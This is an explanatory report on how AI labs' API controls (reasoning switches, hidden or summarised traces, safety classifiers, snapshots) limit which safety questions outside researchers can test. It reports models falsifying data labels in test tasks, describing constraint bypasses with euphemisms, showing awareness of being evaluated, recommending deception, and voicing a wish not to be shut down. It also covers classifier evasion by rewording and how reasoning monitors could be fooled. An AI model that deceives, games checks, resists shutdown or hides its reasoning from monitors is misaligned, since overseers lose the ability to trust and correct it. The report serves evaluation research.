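# How the controls AI labs expose limit which safety questions outsiders can test

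## What outside researchers can change, see and repeat

The companies that build the most capable AI models keep most of them on their own computers. Academics, non-profit evaluators and government institutes study the safety of these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. The company that runs the model therefore decides which settings these researchers can adjust, how much of the model's working they can read, and how long a given version stays online. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, don't have these limits.

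Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before the visible answer. A researcher might want to know whether a model deceives more when it reasons first. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested deceived less. There was fair reason to expect the opposite because, as *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) points out, a model can refine a deceptive plan in its reasoning before any of it shows in the output.

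The Google DeepMind team used dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model picks option A or option B. In one condition, the researchers measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" before the model could write anything. In the other, they first had the model deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or for no stated length. Without deliberation, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Deliberation raised that figure, and longer deliberation generally raised it further. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, favour honesty more, but whether the team set the reasoning level to low, medium or high made almost no difference.

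To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues cut the final decision off a set of traces and asked another model to guess it. The guesses were about 97% accurate for traces that ended in honesty and about 53% accurate for those that ended in deception, which is no better than chance. With a cruder cut that left some decisions in the text, accuracy on deceptive endings was 70% to 81%. They also reworded the dilemmas, drew several traces for each, and added random noise to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes to produce each word. All three changes flipped deceptive answers to honest ones far more often than the reverse. The study measures what models recommend, which may differ from what they do under pressure.

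To run this experiment on a closed model, an outsider would need an interface that lets them change one factor while holding the rest constant, observe the result in enough detail, and repeat the test on the same model.

Changing only one factor at a time can be difficult. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, compared models with thinking switched on and off. It left out OLMo 3.1 because the thinking and non-thinking variants are separate sets of weights, so any difference between them could come from their training rather than from reasoning. Researchers also can't assume that a result from another model would apply. Yuan and colleagues compared pairs of models on dilemmas where reasoning changed the response from deceptive to honest in at least one of the two, and found that on average only about 17% of those dilemmas showed the same change in both.

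A researcher who can read the probability a model assigns to the deceptive option needs one request per dilemma, while one who sees only the chosen letter has to repeat the request and count the answers. If the true probability is 20%, estimating it to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1,500 requests (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.02²). The saving is smaller when the model reasons before answering, because each new reasoning trace can lead to a different probability and the researcher has to sample several anyway.

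To repeat a test, researchers need a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, quote a researcher on what happens without one: "suddenly the model changes halfway through and you're not told." *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) raises the worse possibility that a company could swap versions between the pre-release test and the release, so that the results apply to a model customers never get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that sustained access to one version lets independent groups replicate a result, which makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

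### What happens to a request

An API request is a short structured message. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the company's Claude models, lists its contents: the name of the model, the conversation so far, a cap on the length of the reply, and optional fields for features such as thinking and tools. Another optional field, the system prompt, gives the model context and standing instructions, such as a role to play. In the basic form, the server does not carry the conversation over from one request to the next, so the researcher sends all of it each time and can write the model's earlier turns as well as the user's. On some models the researcher can also write the opening words of the reply, called a prefill, which the model must then continue.

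Models read and write text in tokens, common chunks of characters. OpenAI's *Key concepts* gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization", and a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. At each step the model computes a score z for every token it could write next, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

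Software then draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again. T is the temperature, one of several sampling parameters. A low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high value makes low-scoring tokens more likely. Some interfaces return the logarithms of these probabilities along with the text, and the deception experiment uses these "log probabilities".

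In a deployed product, the model is one part of a larger system. The system may also include tools, such as web search or a place to run code, and safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the classifiers on several recent Claude models can decline a request, which the customer can then send to another Claude model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes safeguards that monitor API traffic to its riskiest models for suspicious activity and may temporarily limit access during a review.

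OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, and that is continually trained on users' behaviour. The API gave direct access to the reasoning model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a test in which a router in the ChatGPT app sent emotional messages to a stricter model without notifying the user.

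A classifier or a router can spoil the deception experiment. If a dilemma about a concealed pregnancy triggers either one and a different model answers, the researcher may attribute to reasoning an effect that the switch caused. Good record-keeping helps when the interface reports the switch. *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, records which model produced each answer.

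### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each parameter would affect performance), and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Grey-box access is everything in between, such as seeing token probabilities or some activations. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

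They matched these levels to tests. Test sets and hand-written attacks need only black-box access, while attacks guided by token probabilities need grey-box access. Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms need more. For these, the authors describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any computation on the model without being able to copy its parameters. They say it supports every test of the model itself that full white-box access does. That weakens the objection that deep access requires handing over the weights, but security risks remain. Charnock and colleagues note that log probabilities alone can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and that access to classifiers could expose ways to evade them.

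Black-box access also prevents an auditor from studying input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. The label is loose, so two evaluators could both report "black-box access" when only one of them was able to run the deception experiment. Charnock and colleagues apply it even to evaluators who read reasoning traces, or who query a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual refusals, with the classifiers off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-box access as the minimum for a serious assessment, preferably with adjustable reasoning effort and temperature.

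### How access shaped research

Bucknall and Trager had already sorted access more finely, by what a researcher does with the model. Their taxonomy has five categories:

- Sampling: sending prompts and collecting outputs, viewing token probabilities, choosing how the next token is drawn.
- Fine-tuning: further training on examples, with a custom objective, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a reward signal.
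- Inspecting: viewing parameters, activations, gradients and other internal values.
- Modifying: changing those values while the model runs. An ablation, for instance, sets one component to zero or to its average in order to measure what it contributes.
- "Meta" access: training data, snapshots from different stages of training, families of related models, and facts about architecture and training.

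The list dates from 2023 and has no entry for reasoning effort or for a trace that the company can show, shorten or hide.

The study examined which of these forms of access researchers used in 66 safety papers, selected from work published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture and from papers that cited it. Industry researchers wrote 37 of the papers, and 26 of those studied a model their own organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did so. Of the other 17, ten used open-source models, five used an API and two used a mixture. None of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Five of the six API-only papers were evaluations, which mostly need only prompts and outputs.

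The sample leans towards insiders because the search started from five AI organisations, so the counts should not be taken to represent the whole field. Counting published papers also misses projects that nobody ran. To learn about those, the authors interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly in academia, described access as a major factor in which projects they pursued. One wanted to compare fine-tuning on examples with fine-tuning by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but could not do the second through OpenAI's API. Others needed abilities that only the largest closed models had at the time.

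Eight interviewees complained that they lacked information about the models, which limits what an experiment can prove. One cited a finding that models trained on human feedback more often express a wish not to be shut down. The interviewee said outsiders can't tell without the training data whether the model learned this from examples or generalised to it unprompted, and only unprompted generalisation would be very worrying. Bucknall and Trager also describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model hadn't been trained that way.

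Several of the researchers interviewed, however, thought that cheap and extensive sampling was enough to answer important safety questions, and some doubted that any method for studying model internals was mature enough yet to use on the largest models. In 2023, then, the case for deeper access was strong for alignment research and for explaining why a model behaves as it does, but weaker for measuring its behavior. The authors went on to propose a dedicated research API.

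Their August 2023 catalogue of commercial APIs shows that the level of access depends little on the technology. OpenAI gave ordinary customers log probabilities for up to five candidate tokens, while Anthropic and Google gave none. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes such differences by separating the aspect of the model (such as its weights or outputs), the style of access (sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying) and the group that receives it (staff, governments, trusted auditors, researchers, the public). Calling a model "closed" would miss these differences, for example when a company lets contracted evaluators read a full reasoning trace but gives customers only a summary. Kembery and colleagues are also wary of a single scale from closed to open, since it suggests that each step towards openness makes a model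 useful for more purposes at a steady rate. This is not true of safety research, where replication depends on access to a fixed snapshot even though that access reveals nothing about the model's internals.

| Control | A safety question it makes testable |
|---|---|
| Switch reasoning on or off in one model | Does the model recommend deception more often when it reasons first? |
| Read the full reasoning trace | Does the trace give warning of a deceptive answer? |
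| Read log probabilities | How close did an honest answer come to being a deceptive one? |
| Set the temperature and sample many times | How often does a rare harmful answer appear? |
| Prefill the reply | Does the model recover once its answer has begun to comply with a harmful request? |
| Turn off safety classifiers | Did the model refuse, or did a filter block the answer? |
| Fine-tune | Can a little further training bring out a dormant dangerous ability? |
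| Modify activations | Does suppressing one internal component change how often the model deceives? |
| Inspect training data | Did a worrying behaviour come from examples or from generalisation? |
| Return to a fixed snapshot | Does an independent team get the same result later? |

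## Parts of the system that cannot be switched off

Researchers running an ablation might want to remove several parts of a deployed AI model: its reasoning, its safety classifiers, the automatic switch to another model, its safety training, any instructions the company adds to the prompt, and the company's tools. Anyone who holds the model's weights can remove most of these parts. Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can remove a part only if the company provides a setting for it, and several of the newest models no longer have a setting that turns off reasoning.

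### Reasoning

Anthropic calls a model's reasoning "thinking". In a request to most current Claude models, a customer can set thinking to "adaptive", which lets the model determine whether and how much to reason, or try to set it to "disabled". A separate effort setting has up to five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists the settings each model accepts, and the table below compares some of these with the nearest equivalents at OpenAI and Google.

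| Model | Can a request turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the reasoning before the answer, and only at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
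| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |

If a Claude model doesn't support a setting, the API returns an error, so a researcher is unlikely to mistake a run with reasoning for one without it. On Sonnet 5.5, the value "between_tools" stops the model from reasoning before it answers. The model still writes short progress updates between tool calls, so a test with reasoning switched off is cleaner for plain questions and answers than for an agent.

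OpenAI's equivalent of "disabled" is an effort level called "none". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells customers to replace "none" with "low" on the newest pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Google Cloud offers no way to turn off thinking on Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro, which belong to the generation before Gemini 4. Some other Gemini 3 models have a "minimal" level, but *ThinkingLevel*, a programming library's documentation on docs.rs, warns that models may still think a little about complex coding tasks at that level.

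Labs have both added and removed the option to turn off reasoning. In Anthropic's Opus line, Opus 4.8 reasons only on request, Opus 5 reasons unless the customer turns it off, and Opus 5.5 always reasons. At OpenAI, the early reasoning models o1 and o3 had no "none" reasoning level, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did, according to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI kept that level in GPT-5.6 but dropped it from its flagship with GPT-6 Astra.

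Some open-weight models also have no switch to turn off reasoning. Tinfoil, a company that hosts such models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as always reasoning, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepts "none" as a reasoning setting. A missing switch may therefore have more to do with how a developer trained the model than with any wish to limit outside research.

Models that can run without reasoning sometimes malfunction when they do. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* explains that with thinking off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call into its visible text. The call never runs, and the text stays in the conversation and affects later turns. If a researcher finds that Opus 5 takes fewer harmful actions as an agent when it can't reason first, the model might have become more cautious, or some of its harmful tool calls might have failed to run.

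### Why low effort cannot stand in for no reasoning

OpenAI's advice to replace "none" with "low" makes sense for a customer who wants quick, cheap answers, but in an experiment it replaces the no-reasoning control with a condition that includes some reasoning. Comparing low, medium and high effort shows only what additional reasoning does, and the first few sentences of reasoning may account for most of the effect. Yuan and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Flash, where all three levels had nearly the same effect, are consistent with this. A team that could set only those levels might have concluded that reasoning has no effect on honesty.

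The effort setting also affects more than reasoning. Anthropic says it controls how much work Claude puts into the whole response, and calls it "soft guidance" rather than a strict limit. A low-effort agent may make fewer tool calls and check less of its work, so it may behave differently for reasons unrelated to how long it reasoned. Ideally a researcher would vary effort and reasoning independently, but Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 don't allow reasoning to be turned off at the two highest effort levels.

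In adaptive mode, Claude skips thinking on some requests, and outsiders can identify these responses because they contain no thinking block. But they are a poor substitute for a condition with thinking switched off. Claude tends to skip thinking on simple requests, so comparing these responses with the rest would compare easy prompts with hard ones.

Asking the model not to reason also works poorly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Fable 5.1 usually follows a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but that in the company's tests such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. Fable 5.2 runs at high effort by default. Even where the line works, it changes the prompt, and a model might take a dilemma less seriously when told to answer it quickly. A researcher could measure this side effect on Sonnet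 5, where thinking can be switched off, by including the line both with thinking on and with thinking off.

Capping the length of the reply doesn't switch off thinking. Thinking counts towards the cap, so a low cap can cut the model off before it answers. Fable 5 always thinks, but a forced tool call still produces a reply with no thinking block. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reject forced tool calls.

### Safety classifiers and fallback

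Ordinary customers can't turn off the classifiers on Anthropic's newest models, and these classifiers block more kinds of request than earlier ones did. The filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 targeted only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes "intentionally broad" safeguards that cover offensive hacking techniques, a large share of biology questions with both good and harmful uses, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and some work on building frontier language models. The safeguards also check whatever the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page that an agent opens during a test can trigger a block.

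The rule on building language models can hinder safety researchers who want to test how much a model could speed up AI research, because the classifiers can block relevant tasks such as distributed training and chip design. Anthropic gives a commercial reason for the rule, which is that its terms restrict the use of Claude to develop competing models. The company acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can also trigger the classifiers.

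When Anthropic's system refuses a request, the response reports the refusal and usually gives one of five categories: cyber, biology, frontier language models, reasoning extraction or general harms. Some refusals come from the model itself. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic says the category shows which one was responsible. An empty category means only that the refusal fits none of the five. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, including those in the biology category, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, so researchers have to pay for them too.

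In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request to Fable 5 or 5.1 may go automatically to an Opus model, unless the user turns this off. The API reroutes blocked requests only for customers who opt in, and the response names the model that answered. Researchers who opt in need to check that name every time. After one switch, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, without the usual marker of a switch. It identifies the conversation by a code computed from its earlier content, so a researcher who sends the same prompt a hundred times could end up sampling the fallback model by mistake.

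OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the customer's history. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an extra check can delay or withhold an answer. OpenAI also says that recent account activity can affect whether the customer sees a notice about a check. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets errors and a warning email, and the whole organisation can lose access after further violations. This undermines a basic assumption of repeated testing, that one trial doesn't affect the next. The same prompt might get an answer on Monday and an error on Friday because of what the researcher sent in between. Sending prompts in random order stops this from favouring one condition over another, but it doesn't recover the missing answers.

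As of 2025, developers using Google's Gemini API could turn off its filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but not protections such as those for child safety.

### What blocked requests hide

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 prompts to a model behind a classifier. The classifier blocks 200 of them, and the model misbehaves on 40 of the 800 it answers, or 5%. The researcher can't tell from these results how often the model would misbehave on all 1,000 prompts with the classifier off, because they don't show how it would respond to the 200 that were blocked.

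Let b be the share of prompts the classifier blocks, m the misbehaviour rate on the prompts the model answers, and x the unknown rate on the blocked ones. The overall rate R is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares:

R = (1 − b)m + bx = (0.8 × 0.05) + 0.2x = 0.04 + 0.2x

The true rate, R, could be anywhere from 4%, if the model would behave well on every blocked prompt (x = 0), to 24%, if it would misbehave on all of them (x = 1). The gap of 20 percentage points equals the share of prompts blocked, so testing more prompts of the same kind won't narrow it.

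A researcher who drops the blocked prompts and reports 5% assumes that the model would behave the same way on the blocked prompts as on the rest. There is little reason to expect that, because the classifier does not block prompts at random. It may block the requests on which the model is most likely to do harm. It may also block the most blatant requests, which safety training has best prepared the model to refuse, and harmless ones that look suspicious.

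Letting another model answer the blocked prompts doesn't help either. If the fallback model misbehaves on 2 of the 200, the total is 42 out of 1,000, or 4.2%. That is the right figure for the two models together, but it doesn't show how the first model would have handled those 200 prompts.

Refusal categories can help a researcher narrow the range of possible misbehavior rates. Suppose 150 of the 200 blocks fall under reasoning extraction because the prompts asked the model to write out its thoughts. The researcher rewords those prompts and gets answers to all 150. If the model still misbehaves on 5% of everything it answers, the overall rate now lies between 4.75% and 9.75%. That range is a quarter as wide as before, although the rewording changes the test slightly.

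With the classifier off, the researcher could run the 200 blocked prompts on the same model and count how many made it misbehave. If 60 did, the overall rate would be 100 in 1,000, or 10%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

How much this matters depends on the subject. A classifier might block very few dilemmas about office honesty, and if it blocked one prompt in 200, the gap would be only half a percentage point. The problem is serious for hacking, biology and AI development, where the classifiers block the most prompts.

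### Versions without safeguards and base models

Safety training changes the model's weights, so no request setting can remove it, whereas a classifier can be turned off without changing the model. To remove the effects of safety training, the lab would have to run a different version of the model.

One such version is the "helpful-only" model. METR, an independent evaluator, has used a version called "railfree" that has no safeguards. These versions are most useful for measuring dangerous abilities. If the released model fails to produce a working attack on a computer system, it may be unable to or it may be holding back, and a version that doesn't refuse helps tell which. That version would be a poor choice for the calculation above, because it would probably comply with many blocked prompts that the released model would refuse, and so overstate how often the released model misbehaves.

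A base model is the model after its initial training on large amounts of text, before the company trains it to follow instructions, refuse requests or behave like an assistant. Comparing it with the finished model can help show where a behaviour came from. If the base model already produced text expressing a wish not to be shut down, the behaviour that worried Bucknall and Trager's interviewee, later training would be a less likely source. But the base model lacks all the later training, so researchers can't tell from this comparison which stage caused a difference. Base models also respond poorly to instructions, so researchers may have to write the test differently for each version.

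Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same capabilities, but comparing them cannot show how a model behaves without safeguards, because Mythos has safeguards too. Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has verified. The model's reasoning is always on, and Anthropic tells Mythos customers to write software that can handle refusals.

### Hidden instructions and tools

The company can also add instructions that the researcher didn't write. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps and doesn't apply them to API requests, so researchers can avoid those prompts by using the API. Even then, the model's input may include more than the researcher's own words. According to Anthropic, the thinking setting and effort level are part of the prompt, so changing the effort level also changes the model's input. Researchers don't see the assembled prompt, so they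 can't remove one added line and measure its effect.

The order of the text can also change between models. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI places the contents of a request's "instructions" field after the rest of the input. A researcher who sends an identical request to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra might see different results because the instructions moved. OpenAI documents the change, and researchers can avoid the problem by putting their instructions at the start of the input themselves.

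Tools are the easiest part to remove, because the researcher chooses which ones to include in an API request. Keeping the same version of a tool is harder. Fable 5.2 accepts an earlier version of Anthropic's tool for operating a computer only on Amazon Bedrock, so anyone repeating an older test with that version has to run it there.

### The labs' case for keeping safeguards on

Anthropic argues that people could use Fable 5 to carry out large-scale cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and that it could not offer the model to the public without strong safeguards. It had previously released models of this class only to a small number of vetted partners. If any customer could turn off the classifiers, attackers would do so too, and an attacker can claim to be a researcher. This is a strong argument against a public off switch, but a weaker one against giving vetted researchers a switch,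 or running their blocked prompts for them and returning only a count.

The argument also doesn't carry over well to reasoning. Anthropic says reasoning improves performance on difficult tasks, so a model without it should generally be less useful to an attacker. A lab could reply that reasoning makes its models behave better, and Yuan and colleagues' findings on honesty support that. But outsiders can't check whether those findings hold for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra unless they can turn reasoning off.

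Labs can also argue that outsiders should test the whole system with its classifiers on, because that is what the public uses. For some questions that is right. In the example above, if a block counts as a safe outcome, the deployed system misbehaves on exactly 4% of the prompts, and the researcher needs no special access to measure this. The range of 4% to 24% describes instead how often the model would misbehave without the classifier.

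Once people start evading the classifier, the safety of the deployed system depends partly on how the model would respond to the prompts the classifier blocks. Suppose attackers get 10% of the blocked prompts through by rewording them, and the model treats the reworded prompts as it would the originals. If x is the share of blocked prompts on which the model would misbehave, the system's misbehaviour rate is 0.04 + 0.02x, which is between 4% and 6%. If x is 30%, the rate is 4.6%. The more often attackers succeed, the more the rate depends on x, which outsiders can't measure while the classifier is on.

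## Hidden and summarised reasoning

Customers who can't switch off a model's reasoning usually can't read all of it either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the reasoning trace from ordinary API customers and offer at most a reasoning summary in its place.

### How a trace becomes a summary

On current Claude models, according to Anthropic, a trace goes through four steps:

1. The model writes the trace and draws on it to produce the answer. The customer pays for every token of it.
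2. If the customer has set "display" to "summarized", a different model shortens the trace. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary.
3. The API returns a "thinking block" ahead of the answer, with the summary inside. Customers who haven't asked for a summary get a block with an empty text field, which is the default on Claude 5 and later models.
4. The block also holds an encrypted copy of the full trace. The customer sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

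No display setting returns the raw reasoning trace. A customer who asks the model to write out its reasoning in the answer may get a refusal on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5.

When working as agents, several recent Claude models write progress updates for the person watching. In "summarized" mode, these updates look the same as summaries of the model's reasoning, so a researcher looking for signs of concealment could confuse text written for an audience with the model's own reasoning.

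OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning either. Customers can opt in to a summary, but for the latest models their organisation may first have to complete verification. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a similar arrangement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text by default | None on newer models | None | None |
| On request | Summary | Summary | Summary, if the model reasoned enough |
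| Raw trace | No display setting returns it | Not exposed | Not returned |
| How reasoning carries over to later turns | Encrypted copy | Encrypted copy, or stored on the server | Encrypted copy, or stored on the server |
| Length of the trace | Part of the billed output | Exact token count | Exact token count |

A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* also confirmed that o3 sometimes leaves out summaries, particularly when a request includes tools. Tests of agents depend on tools, so summaries would be missing mostly from those tests.

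Anthropic returned the full reasoning trace with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models. In October 2025, it still told customers who needed full traces in "rare cases" to contact its sales team. It also warned that its way of summarising could change, which would make summaries from different months harder to compare. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), developers who used OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, paid for the reasoning but didn't get even a summary. The Chinese lab DeepSeek then showed all users the full trace of its R1 model.

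It isn't always obvious whether a researcher has a model's raw reasoning trace or a summary of it. *A False Average* (2026) surveys 55 reasoning models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It counts all the open-weight families and Claude, 35 models in total, as returning the raw trace. But Anthropic says the Claude text is a summary.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

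Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. Researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint towards one option, and check whether the trace mentions the cue when it changes the answer.
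- The model may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words themselves don't describe that computation. Researchers alter or remove parts of the trace and check whether performance falls as expected.
- The model may hide information in its choice or order of words. Researchers paraphrase the trace and check whether performance drops.

An outsider can run the first half of the cue test on any model, because it only requires comparing answers with and without the hint. The second half requires the trace. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers, and the summaries mention the hint in 48 of those cases. Let f be the share of traces that mention it, k the share of those mentions that the summariser keeps, and s the share the researcher sees:

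s = f × k

If the summariser keeps every mention of the hint, 48% of the traces were open about it. If it keeps 80% of mentions, the true figure is 60%, and if it keeps half, it is 96%. As long as the summariser never invents a mention, the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 100%, and running more prompts doesn't narrow the range. To measure the share of mentions the summariser keeps, someone would have to compare summaries with traces, and the Social Science Research Council noted in 2025 that no tools existed for doing so. Each company also uses its own summariser, so a difference between Claude and GPT might come from the summarisers.

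OpenAI could use raw traces to check whether its own model's reasoning mentioned what had influenced its answers. In one set of health questions in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a rationale that appeared independent of that opinion. An outsider who saw the same rationale in a summary couldn't tell whether the model or the summariser had left the patient's opinion out.

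For the other two tests, the researcher has to edit the trace, not just read it, and let the model continue from the edited version. Anthropic's API doesn't allow this. If a customer types something into the empty text field and sends the block back, the server ignores that text and uses the encrypted copy. Publishing every trace would therefore make the cue test possible but not the other two.

Outsiders can run a rougher version. In a Claude conversation without tools, a customer can leave out the reasoning from earlier turns and compare the next answer with and without it. This shows whether the earlier reasoning affected the answer, but not which sentence in it had the effect.

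The labs' own reports only partly fill the gap. Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness in different ways.

### Plans to deceive and suspicion of a test

A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave worse when it has no such suspicion. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tests models for deception, faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Apollo had three days with a near-final version and could read its traces on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

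Astra misbehaved much less often in these tests, but Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, given the short testing period and Astra's awareness of being evaluated. Astra expressed that awareness in its traces in 41.1% of samples at the xhigh effort level and 50.6% at max.

Apollo could compare how often Astra and Sol falsified labels, but it had no access to Sol's reasoning traces, so it couldn't check whether Sol expressed awareness of being tested less often than Astra. It used the older GPT-5.5 instead, which expressed such awareness in 27.7% of samples at xhigh effort.

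A summary could easily lose this kind of evidence. The thought that a task looks artificial may take up one sentence in a trace of several thousand words and contribute nothing to the solution, so a summariser that preserves the "key ideas", as Anthropic describes its own, could reasonably drop it. A summary could also obscure deception. "I could change the labels, but that would be wrong" and "I'll change the labels and say nothing" might both become "considers changing the labels". Yuan and colleagues' test, in which a second model predicted the decision from a trace with its ending removed, would also fail on summaries, because it required finding the exact sentence where the decision appeared and a summary doesn't keep the original sentences.

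### Whether a monitor would catch misconduct

Labs use other models to read traces and flag misconduct. To test how well this works, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol act as a monitor and answer questions about what Astra had done. One version of the monitor was given only the trace, another only the actions and final output, and a third all of these. OpenAI scored them with "g-mean²", the share of misconduct the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent runs it clears. Monitors given the trace scored substantially higher than those given only the actions and final output.

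Wording mattered on the coding tasks that had no legitimate solution. Astra tended to describe its workaround as a normal way of dividing up the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote openly that it was bypassing the constraint. A summariser could make the monitor look better than it is by restating Astra's euphemism plainly, or worse by softening Sol's admission. An outsider who gives summaries to a monitor is therefore testing the monitor and the summariser together.

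Summaries also hide changes in how models write. Davies and Bearman cite an incident report in which OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' traces, presumably because the originals were hard to read. Davies and Bearman want labs to publish a legibility score from 0 to 4. Nobody can work out that score from a summary, because the summariser turns even a garbled trace into ordinary prose.

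Monitoring also depends on whether a model can reshape its trace at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduces CoT-Control, a test of this with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain keywords, writing only in lowercase, or adding a given word to every sentence. OpenAI ran it on 13 reasoning models. The frontier models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. They complied slightly more often when told that someone was monitoring the trace.

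OpenAI found the low scores reassuring, since a model that can't write its reasoning in lowercase may also be unable to disguise a plan. It acknowledges that following an instruction is only a proxy for hiding something unprompted.

OpenAI had the raw traces of its own models, and anyone can get the traces of an open-weight model by running it. The announcement doesn't explain how the team got traces for any closed models from other companies. The suite is public, so outsiders can send the same tasks to Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, but they can't score the results from a summary of the reasoning. If the model reasoned entirely in lowercase, for example, the summary might still have capital letters.

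Outside teams have therefore worked with models whose traces they can read. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, used Qwen3, OLMo 3.1 and GLM-5.2 for their main experiments and compared scores across twelve models. Models that were better at adding things to their traces or changing their style tended to be worse at leaving things out, with an average correlation of −0.29. Skill at leaving things out often went with being harder to monitor, while the other skills mostly went with being easier to monitor. A single overall score, like the one OpenAI reported for its 13 models, could hide that difference. Although GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, the team used it through an API that didn't return probabilities for the reasoning tokens, so they left it out of part of the analysis.

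The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly compares Beam's monitorability with that of GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because GLM-5.3-Flash exposes its full reasoning trace.

### Editing and sharing conversations

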